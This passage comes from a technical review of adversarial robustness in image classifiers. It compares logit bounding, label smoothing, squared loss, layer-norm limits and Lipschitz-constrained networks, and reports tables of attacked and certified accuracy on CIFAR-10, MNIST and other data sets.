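Seven cannot be a general threshold for safety, because dividing the logits by a constant can bring any network below it. In another part of the experiment, Kanai and colleagues passed the last layer's values $z$ through $\gamma\tanh(z)$ before softmax. With $\gamma=1$ and ten classes, the logit vector cannot be longer than $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.2, but these networks were still vulnerable when the values before the hyperbolic tangent, which have no finite optimum, were large.

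Kanai and colleagues therefore designed a function that reaches its maximum at a finite input. With $s(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, their bounded logit function is

$$g(z)=2\bigl\{z\,s(z)+s(z)-z\,s(z)^2\bigr\}-1.$$

The function resembles the hyperbolic tangent but peaks at 1.2 when $z$ is about 2.4, then declines towards 1. Its minimum is at −2.4. Increasing the correct class's $z$ beyond 2.4 would raise the loss, so both the logits and the inputs to the function have finite optima. With $\gamma=1$ and ten classes, the optimal gap between the correct class's logit and the others is 2.4, which gives a confidence of 55%. In the trained networks, the largest input to the function was close to 2.4 for every $\gamma$, as the theorem predicts.

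A variant that also trains $\gamma$ serves as a control. A larger $\gamma$ always lowers the loss, so the logits can again grow without limit. This variant did not improve on an ordinary network.

Kanai and colleagues then measured the average operator norm of the convolutional layers. This norm takes the size of a perturbation to be its largest entry instead of its Euclidean length. TRADES, in the last column, is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's output probabilities for an image and its perturbed version.

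| Training | Ordinary logits | Bounded, fixed $\gamma$ | Bounded, trained $\gamma$ | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.6 | 11.2 | 20.1 | – |
| Adversarial | 17.1 | 4.4 | 16.8 | 13.3 |

Label smoothing and logit squeezing also produced smaller layer norms than ordinary training, although none of these methods penalises the weights directly. This supports the first half of the chain, since the norms shrank when the incentive for large logits was removed. All the networks shared weight decay and early stopping, and the ordinary network's norms would probably have been larger without them.

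The robustness results depend heavily on the attack. The next table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after standard training, with adversarial perturbations limited to 8/255.

| Attack | Ordinary | Logit squeezing | Label smoothing | Bounded logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPSA | 0.3% | 23.5% | 24.9% | 23.4% |
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 20.1% | 27.6% | 31.7% |
| PGD with automatic step size | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 3.8% |
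| The same, aimed at specific wrong classes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On CIFAR-10, small logits made adversarial examples harder to find but did not remove them from the permitted region. The targeted attack in the last row found adversarial examples for every image, and did so again on a larger residual network. Kanai and colleagues took the gains under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, as evidence that small logits do more than hide gradients, but they allowed that attack only 5,000 queries per image.

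The bounded function's slope has the opposite sign beyond its peak, which could mislead attacks. Kanai and colleagues tested this by replacing the function with the hyperbolic tangent while computing the PGD attack. The replacement helped the attack only on networks with standard training and at perturbation limits above 10/255, so the slope beyond the peak explains little of the apparent robustness.

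The two tables also let us compare norms with robustness. With standard training, bounded logits reduced the average layer norm from 19.6 to 11.2, but accuracy under the targeted attack stayed at zero. With adversarial training, the norm fell from 17.1 to 4.4 and accuracy rose from 46.1% to 46.2%. The comparison is imperfect because Kanai and colleagues chose the strength of each method separately for each attack, so the networks in the two tables may differ. ResNet-18 also uses batch normalisation, which weakens the connection between a layer's norm and the signal it passes on. Still, if the norms were the main cause of adversarial sensitivity, a fourfold reduction should have had a visible effect on robustness.

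On MNIST, some of the benefit survived the targeted attack. With a limit of 0.15 per pixel, a small convolutional network was 44.2% accurate after ordinary training, 49.7% with logit squeezing, 57.0% with bounded logits and 61.7% with label smoothing. A larger network improved from 27.7% to between 37.9% and 39.8%. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Kanai and colleagues did not set aside validation images for choosing the best setting. They also restarted the attack only five times, whereas Mosbach and colleagues had needed thousands of restarts on MNIST to expose the weakness of logit squeezing.

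Kanai and colleagues leave open why small logits can improve robustness. They give smaller Lipschitz constants as one reason, and support this by adding random noise to eight training images. The loss varied by 9.38 on average for the ordinary network and by only 1.28 with bounded logits. But bounding the logits also directly limits the loss, which stays between 0.6 and 4.6 with $\gamma=1$ and ten classes, however sensitive the lower layers are. A flatter loss is therefore not evidence that the decision boundary has moved away from the images.

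### A report that a hyperbolic tangent helps

In *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018) obtained better results with a final layer based on the hyperbolic tangent, which they tested on CIFAR-10 with three architectures. The table shows networks trained without adversarial training, and the distances are the median Euclidean lengths of the perturbations that fooled them.

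| Network | Median distance, without and with tanh layer | Accuracy at 8/255, without and with tanh layer |
|---|---|---|
| AllCNN | 0.13; 0.19 | 1.1%; 19.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 0.09; 0.20 | 0.0%; 10.1% |
| ResNeXt-34 | 0.09; 0.34 | 0.0%; 26.7% |

Unlike the layer that failed for Kanai and colleagues, theirs first applies batch normalisation without trainable parameters, and then computes $t\tanh(x/t)$ with a trainable $t$. The normalisation prevents the inputs to the hyperbolic tangent from growing. Suppose that ten classes are equally common and that each input depends only on whether the image belongs to the corresponding class. Normalising to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 then gives 3 for the correct class and −1/3 for the others. The gap is at most about 3.3 however large the weights become, and the hyperbolic tangent can only narrow it. This layer is therefore closer to the bounded logit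 function than to a plain hyperbolic tangent.

The conflicting results could be due to the difference in design or to the attacks. Finlay and colleagues used PGD with a software library's default settings. They also ran a gradient-free attack and found it weaker, but this does not show that PGD was strong enough. Accuracy with bounded logits was 31.7% against Square Attack, higher than the new layer's best of 26.7%, but the targeted attack reduced the accuracy with bounded logits to zero.

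One pattern in the results suggests the attack sometimes failed. When Finlay and colleagues added the layer to an adversarially trained ResNeXt-34, the error rate fell only from 13.5% to 12.7% at a perturbation length of 0.1, but from 99.9% to 87.2% at a length of 1.5. A real shift of the boundary could produce this pattern, but so could an attack that gets stuck on some images however large a perturbation is allowed. Targeted attacks with restarts could distinguish the two explanations.

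### Squared loss and other replacements for cross-entropy

Squared loss removes the incentive for unlimited weight growth without modifying the labels or the network. *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy* (2020) found it at least as accurate as cross-entropy in 22 of 28 tasks. *Fit without fear* (2021) gives a theoretical reason to prefer squared loss, which is that it can lead to weights that fit the targets exactly, whereas cross-entropy leads away from such solutions.

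*Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (Hu, Wang and Wang, 2021) proves that training very wide networks with squared loss yields a margin bounded away from zero, which guarantees some robustness. The proof applies in the neural tangent kernel regime, where a network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights during training. In experiments on artificial data and real images, squared loss gave about the same test error as cross-entropy but noticeably better robustness and calibration.

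Other evidence makes it doubtful that finite logits are the reason. Khromov and Singh found that the slope of networks grew almost as much with squared loss as with cross-entropy. Nar and colleagues' robust network used squared loss, but on pairs of examples, which changes more than the incentive. For ten classes, label smoothing with a share of 0.85 produces the same output gap of 1 as squared loss. Strong smoothing can defeat standard PGD without providing robustness, so networks trained with squared loss need to be tested with the same targeted attacks and varied starting points before anyone can attribute a gain to the loss.

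Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Probabilistically Compact Loss with Logit Constraints*, replace cross-entropy with a loss based on the gaps between probabilities:

$$\sum_{i\neq y}\max(0,\;p_i+\xi-p_y).$$

The loss is zero once the probability of the correct class exceeds that of every other class by $\xi$. With two classes and $\xi=0.9$, this requires a logit gap of about 2.9. Li and colleagues still constrain the logits, because a small perturbation can close even a wide probability gap if the gap changes steeply with the input. They report better robustness than with cross-entropy. Their reasoning agrees with Shafahi and colleagues' ratio, in which the gap matters only relative to the gradient.

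### Comparison with adversarial training

In the tests with restarts or targeted attacks, adversarial training was the more robust method on every data set. For example, on MNIST at a limit of 0.15, the small network was 91.9% accurate under the targeted attack with adversarial training and 61.7% accurate with label smoothing. These comparisons date from 2018 to 2020, but Kanai and colleagues' targeted attack uses the same difference of logits ratio as AutoAttack, which was still the standard in 2025 according to Yu and colleagues.

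Small logits might still help when combined with adversarial training. Kanai and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, and the table gives the accuracy under their targeted attack.

| Method, with adversarial training | ResNet-18 | Wide residual network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logits | 46.1% | 51.6% |
| Logit squeezing | 47.4% | 51.4% |
| Label smoothing | 47.6% | 52.0% |
| Bounded logits | 46.2% | 51.0% |
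| TRADES | 49.9% | 53.8% |

Apart from TRADES, no method improved on ordinary adversarial training by more than 1.5 percentage points, and two did slightly worse on the larger network. Each value comes from a single training run with the best of several settings, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

Label smoothing can also make an adversarially trained network appear more robust than it is. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) demonstrates this with a method that combines one-step adversarial training, a large random starting perturbation and label smoothing, where the smoothing masks the gradients near the training images. The paper also cites Pang and colleagues' finding that moderate smoothing improves adversarial training but excessive smoothing reduces robustness, and warns that leading methods of the time had begun to use more smoothing.

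## Experiments that limit the norms of the layers

Another way to test the claim is to keep cross-entropy and one-hot labels but stop the weights from growing. If large layer norms make a network easy to attack, limiting them should increase its robust radius. The results so far seem to conflict. Strong penalties on individual layers have made networks more fragile, but a hard limit on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network has made them much harder to fool.

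### What each method does to a weight matrix

Besides taking the usual gradient step, weight decay with strength $\lambda$ and learning rate $\eta$ multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step. This shrinks all singular values of a matrix by the same factor. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) describes a more selective penalty by Yoshida and Miyato, $\tfrac\lambda2\sum_l\|W_l\|_2^2$. Its gradient for a layer is $\lambda\sigma uv^\top$, where $\sigma$ is the largest singular value and $u$ and $v$ are its singular vectors, so the penalty shrinks only that singular value.

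Liang and Huang (2021), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, introduce norm decay. One version penalises the operator norm obtained when vectors are measured by their largest absolute entry. For a matrix, this norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, and for a convolutional layer, it is the largest sum of absolute kernel weights leading to one output channel. The penalty moves the weights in that row or channel towards zero by equal amounts and does not change the others. A second version uses column sums instead.

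Three other methods limit the norms directly. Singular-value clipping lowers any singular value above a chosen cap to that cap. Spectral normalisation divides the weight matrix by its largest singular value before the network uses it. An orthogonal layer has only singular values of 1, so it never changes the length of a vector. The table shows the effect of each method on a diagonal matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 0.2, ignoring the gradient of the loss.

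| Method | Singular values afterwards |
|---|---|
| Weight decay, one step with $\eta\lambda=0.1$ | 2.7, 0.9, 0.18 |
| Penalty on the squared spectral norm, same step | 2.7, 1, 0.2 |
| Norm decay, one step of 0.1 | 2.9, 1, 0.2 |
| Clipping at 1 | 1, 1, 0.2 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1, 0.33, 0.07 |
| Orthogonal layer | 1, 1, 1 |

The penalties in the first three rows compete with the loss, and the norm settles where the two balance.

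Orthogonal layers usually compute their weights from other parameters that training can change freely. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use

$$W=I-2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top,$$

which is orthogonal for any $V$ with linearly independent columns. If $V$ is the single column $(1,1)$, for example, $W$ swaps the two coordinates of its input and reverses their signs.

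### Smaller norms without more robustness

Liang and Huang trained four convolutional classifiers on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, singular-value clipping and both versions of norm decay, each at four strengths. They then tested the networks with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks to guard against masking by large logits. Accuracy was almost zero for perturbations of 4/255 or 8/255 per pixel, so they compared the networks at 1/255. The table gives accuracy under attack at the strongest setting of each method.

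| Network | No limit | Weight decay | Clipping at 0.5 | Norm decay, columns | Norm decay, rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2% | 56.3% | 48.8% | 56.5% | 56.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0% | 28.2% | 35.2% | 24.5% | 20.0% |
| SENet-18 | 35.7% | 23.5% | 30.5% | 33.6% | 28.6% |
| RegNetX-200MF | 34.8% | 23.7% | 27.7% | 29.2% | 23.2% |

Every value is 1.8 to 17 percentage points lower than without a limit. But accuracy on unaltered images improved by 1.1 to 2.6 points with the best setting for each network. Liang and Huang conclude that limiting the norms helps generalisation but can slightly reduce robustness.

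Of the 48 milder settings, 22 gave higher robust accuracy than no limit. The largest gain was on ResNet-18, where clipping at 1.5 raised robust accuracy from 37.0% to 43.2%. None of the settings improved it on RegNetX. These results contradict the idea that smaller norms reliably increase robustness, without showing that they reliably reduce it.

Liang and Huang suggest that a network with tightly limited weights may have to become steeper near the images to stay accurate. Another explanation is that, in networks with batch normalisation, a stronger penalty may change robustness by changing the direction of the weights that training finds. Rescaling the weights before a batch normalisation layer does not change the network's output, but their length still affects training. If weight decay halves the length of such a weight vector, its gradient doubles, and the same learning rate turns the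 vector about four times as far.

Limits on the norms of single layers also constrain the Lipschitz constant of the whole network only loosely. A residual block adds its input to the output of its layers, so even if those layers have a combined norm of at most 1, the block can double the distance between two inputs. The eight blocks of a ResNet-18 could increase it 256-fold, not counting the scaling factors of batch normalisation.

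In a second experiment, Liang and Huang trained the same four architectures with three kinds of adversarial training, then measured the norms of the layers. The norms were similar to those of ordinary networks or larger. They were especially large in the ResNet and the SENet, although these networks were far more robust than their ordinary counterparts.

By contrast, Kanai and colleagues found that adversarial training and TRADES both lowered the average layer norm of ResNet-18. The reduction was at most a third, which is small compared with the gain in robustness. The two studies differ on whether robust networks have slightly smaller norms, but neither found that robustness requires small norms.

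### How a robust network can have large norms

Liang and Huang break the usual argument into three steps and prove that the first two can fail. The steps are that large layer norms make the global Lipschitz constant large, that a large global constant makes the local constant near the data large, and that a steep slope near the data changes predictions.

Their first proposition is that a ReLU network can have arbitrarily large norms in every layer and a Lipschitz constant of zero. One example is a network with one neuron per layer and weights of 100, −100 and 100. The first ReLU's output is never negative, so the second ReLU's input is never positive and the network always outputs zero. This network is useless as a classifier, but the earlier example with layer norms of 14.1 and a Lipschitz constant of 1 showed the same cancellation in a network whose output depends on its input.

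The second proposition concerns data in which examples from different classes are always more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. Some network then classifies every example correctly under every perturbation up to $\varepsilon$, and its Lipschitz constant can be as large as one likes. For example, with a negative training example at −1 and a positive one at 1, the network

$$f(x)=\max(0,100x+1)-\max(0,100x-1)-1$$

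outputs −1 for every $x$ below −0.01 and 1 for every $x$ above 0.01. Its Lipschitz constant is 100, but both examples have a robust radius of 1, the best possible for this pair.

Rescaling alone would not produce this result. Liang and Huang's definition requires the output to stay within 0.5 of the number that stands for the correct class, so a robust network can be steep only away from the data. They cite evidence that the classes of CIFAR-10 are far enough apart for the assumption to hold at the usual attack sizes. The proposition proves that such a network exists but does not show that training would produce it.

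### Fixing the Lipschitz constant of the whole network

The opposing argument starts with a limit on the network's overall Lipschitz constant $K$. For two classes and a single output $f$, an input's distance from the decision boundary is at least $|f(x)|/K$. A network with a fixed $K$ can't enlarge its outputs indefinitely by scaling its weights. Once its output changes as fast as $K$ allows, it can produce a larger output at an example only if the boundary is farther away.

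If a network with $K=1$ outputs −1 for the example at −1 and 1 for the example at 1, it must equal $x$ everywhere between them, because any other function would have a slope greater than 1 somewhere. The decision boundary is therefore exactly halfway between the two examples.

Béthune and colleagues prove that cross-entropy has a minimum among functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. In their test on MNIST without such a limit, the spectral norm of a network's weights grew fivefold over 25 epochs, while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%.

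*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks around one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a logit margin of 10.2 but loses all of it within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a margin of only 0.34, but this gives it a certified radius of about 0.24, so fooling it takes a perturbation more than three times as long.

### How the temperature sets the trade-off

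Even when the Lipschitz constant is fixed, moving the boundary away from one example may bring it closer to another. The softmax temperature determines how the loss trades off these distances. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, point out that dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ also divides the network's Lipschitz constant by $T$. Training a network with $K=1$ at a temperature of 0.1 is therefore the same as training one with $K=10$ at a temperature of 1.

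Suppose that nine positive examples lie at $x=0$ and one negative example lies at $x=0.4$. If the output at the positive examples is $p$, the output at the negative one can be no lower than $p-0.4K$. The total loss is then

$$9\log(1+e^{-p})+\log(1+e^{\,p-0.4K}).$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives $e^{2p}-8e^{p}-9e^{0.4K}=0$, a quadratic equation in $e^p$. The table shows the solution for three values of $K$.

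| $K$ | Equivalent temperature at $K=1$ | Output at the nine positives | Their distance to the boundary | Negative example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.24 | 2.24 | misclassified |
| 10 | 0.1 | 3.28 | 0.33 | correct, distance 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 21.1 | 0.21 | correct, distance 0.19 |

With $K=1$, classifying the negative example correctly would leave the nine positive ones with outputs below 0.4, and so a high loss. Misclassifying the negative example gives a lower total loss, so accuracy is 90% and the boundary is far from the nine positive examples. Above a $K$ of about 7.1, the network classifies all ten correctly, but the boundary is much closer to the nine. As $K$ rises from 1 to 100, their outputs grow ninefold while their robust radius shrinks to less than a tenth of its original value.

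At a large $K$, outputs can be large even near the boundary, so an example can have a tiny loss without being far from it. The examples closest to the boundary then dominate training, as they do when the weights of an unconstrained network grow. At a very small $K$, the loss is almost a straight line, and every example counts equally. Béthune and colleagues prove that, with classes of equal size, training then maximises the average certified radius, where the radius of a misclassified example is negative. The resulting classifier can have an error rate close to one half even when the classes do not overlap.

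This temperature matters only during training, since rescaling a finished network does not change its certified radius. Chiron and colleagues compared training-time and later rescaling on CIFAR-10 by checking calibration, which is how closely a network's confidence matches its accuracy. A network trained with $K=1$ needed its logits multiplied by about 1.85 afterwards to be well calibrated. Among networks trained at different values of $K$, calibration was best at about $K=32$. If the limit had only rescaled the logits, the two numbers would have agreed. They attribute the mismatch mainly to the much lower accuracy of the network with $K=1$.

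They use calibration to choose $K$ automatically. After each epoch, their method finds the temperature that best calibrates the network on held-out images and divides $K$ by it, so an overconfident network gets a tighter limit. On CIFAR-10, $K$ settled near 35 from starting values between 0.01 and 10.

### Certified accuracy and what it costs

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which it has a certified radius of at least a given size. The table gives Chiron and colleagues' results for ResNet-18-type networks on CIFAR-10. The attack allows perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.5, and the certificates are for a length of 36/255, or about 0.14.

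| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0% | 0.3% | – |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 87.0% | 61.9% | – |
| $K=1$ | 63.1% | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| $K=4$ | 78.2% | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| $K=16$ | 85.5% | 46.1% | 47.2% |
| $K=32$ | 86.7% | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| $K=128$ | 88.6% | 32.8% | 0.8% |
| Automatic $K$, offset of 3 | 76.9% | 53.0% | 63.1% |

The highest certified accuracy, 63.1%, comes with a drop of 16 percentage points in ordinary accuracy. Training for the network in the last row also subtracted an offset of 3 from the correct logit, so that this logit had to exceed the others by a larger margin.

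Certified accuracy collapses at $K=128$ because the certificate then requires a logit margin of 25.6. An example's cross-entropy is practically zero at that margin, so training puts almost no pressure on the network to reach it. At $K=4$, the required margin is only 0.8, and increasing the margin beyond that still lowers the loss noticeably.

The certificate greatly understates robustness at large $K$. With $K=128$, it covers almost none of the images at 0.14, although a third of them withstand AutoAttack at 0.5. AutoAttack could have missed some adversarial examples, but given how it performs elsewhere, that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

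These results are the best support for link 3 so far, but networks with a fixed constant also differ from ordinary ones in architecture. Liang and Huang objected to earlier work of this kind because one cannot tell which difference produced the gain. The constrained networks share an architecture, so comparing them with one another avoids this problem. Lowering $K$ from 128 to 4 raised accuracy under attack from 32.8% to 51.8%, although ordinary accuracy fell by 10 points. The limit itself therefore had an effect, and it must have worked by changing where training put the boundary. The much larger gap between 0.3% and 32.8% could come from either the architecture or the limit.

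An adversarially trained network had almost the same ordinary accuracy as the network with $K=32$ and was 20 points more accurate under AutoAttack, though without a guarantee.

On harder data sets, certified accuracy is much lower. With an automatic $K$ and no offset, Chiron and colleagues report 57.3% ordinary and 10.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-100, and 42.8% and 12.9% on Tiny-ImageNet, again at 36/255. Their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an offset is 34.5% in one comparison and 25.8% in another, so small differences in certified accuracy mean little.

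Robustness also depends on the type of perturbation. Liang and Huang tested an earlier network with orthogonal layers and found an accuracy of only 8.4% when each pixel could change by up to 8/255. On a CIFAR-10 image, such a perturbation can have a Euclidean length of 1.74, about 12 times the radius for which researchers usually certify these networks. The low accuracy is therefore consistent with the guarantee, which covers only perturbations within the certified radius.

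Much recent work tries to reduce the loss of accuracy. ReLUs contribute to it because they set negative values to zero, which shrinks the signal, and the layers are not allowed to enlarge it again. Lai and colleagues instead use an activation that sorts pairs of values, which preserves the signal's length. They also argue that a network with a fixed Lipschitz constant has too little capacity to give every example a large margin. Their loss therefore reduces the reward for margins that are already large, leaving more capacity for the other examples. They report the best certified results at the time on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet.

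More training data also helps. Brau and colleagues report that images from generative models have added up to 8 points of certified accuracy, and that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 points.

A certificate also depends on computing $K$ correctly. Brau and colleagues warn that the power method, the usual way to estimate a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes $K$ too small and the certified radius too large. They describe a demonstration by Tobler and colleagues in which a flawed program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

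### Transformers

Limiting the norms of a standard transformer's weight matrices does not give it a finite Lipschitz constant, because the slope of an attention layer grows with its inputs. Brau and colleagues describe several replacements. One computes attention from the squared distance between two tokens' vectors instead of their inner product, but its bound gets worse as the text gets longer. LipsFormer, a vision transformer, replaces every component that lacks a finite constant, including the attention scores and the layer normalisation.

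So far these designs have served mainly to stabilise training. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. For text, they cite work by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that measures perturbations by the number of edits. One pass through the network certifies a number of edits below which the prediction cannot change. This guarantee suits language better than a bound on small continuous changes. However, almost all the evidence that norm limits improve robustness still comes from image classifiers.

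### Norms near the data

Roth and colleagues connect adversarial training with a different kind of norm limit. Near an input $x$, a ReLU network is a linear function as long as no neuron switches on or off. Its slopes form the Jacobian

$$J(x)=W_L\,\Phi_{L-1}(x)\,W_{L-1}\cdots\Phi_1(x)\,W_1,$$

where each $\Phi_l(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. The operator norm of $J(x)$ may be far smaller than the product of the layers' norms, partly because the inactive neurons drop out.

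An attack that changes the logits as much as possible within a distance $\varepsilon$ uses the perturbation $\delta$ that maximises $\|J(x)\delta\|$, which changes them by $\varepsilon\|J(x)\|_2$. Training the network to keep its logits stable under this attack therefore penalises the operator norm of the Jacobian at the training examples. Roth and colleagues prove, for a range of norms, that adversarial training is equivalent to this kind of penalty when its loss is on the distance between the logits of the original and perturbed inputs. Adversarial training on cross-entropy does not exactly fit this form.

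In these experiments, adversarial perturbations lined up with the directions that the Jacobian stretches most, and adversarial training reduced the Jacobian's singular values. Both adversarial training and a direct penalty on the Jacobian made networks much more linear around the data than ordinary training did.

This explains how adversarially trained networks can have large layer norms. Roth and colleagues describe an ideal robust classifier that is nearly constant around each class and changes sharply in between, so its global Lipschitz constant is large even though its slope near the data is almost zero. The network with outputs of −1 and 1 and a slope of 100 near $x=0$ is an example. A penalty on the Jacobian at the two training examples would not change this network, whereas a penalty on its global Lipschitz constant would flatten the transition without making the network more robust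 at either example.

However, a small slope at the examples is not enough for robustness. Moving the steep part of that network from 0 to −0.95 leaves the slope at both examples at zero but reduces the robust radius of the negative example from 1 to 0.05. Adversarial training with perturbations of 0.1 would detect this because the attack would cross the boundary, but a penalty on the slope at the example itself would not. A global limit of $K=1$ excludes such a network, but it also excludes the robust network with the sharp transition in the middle.
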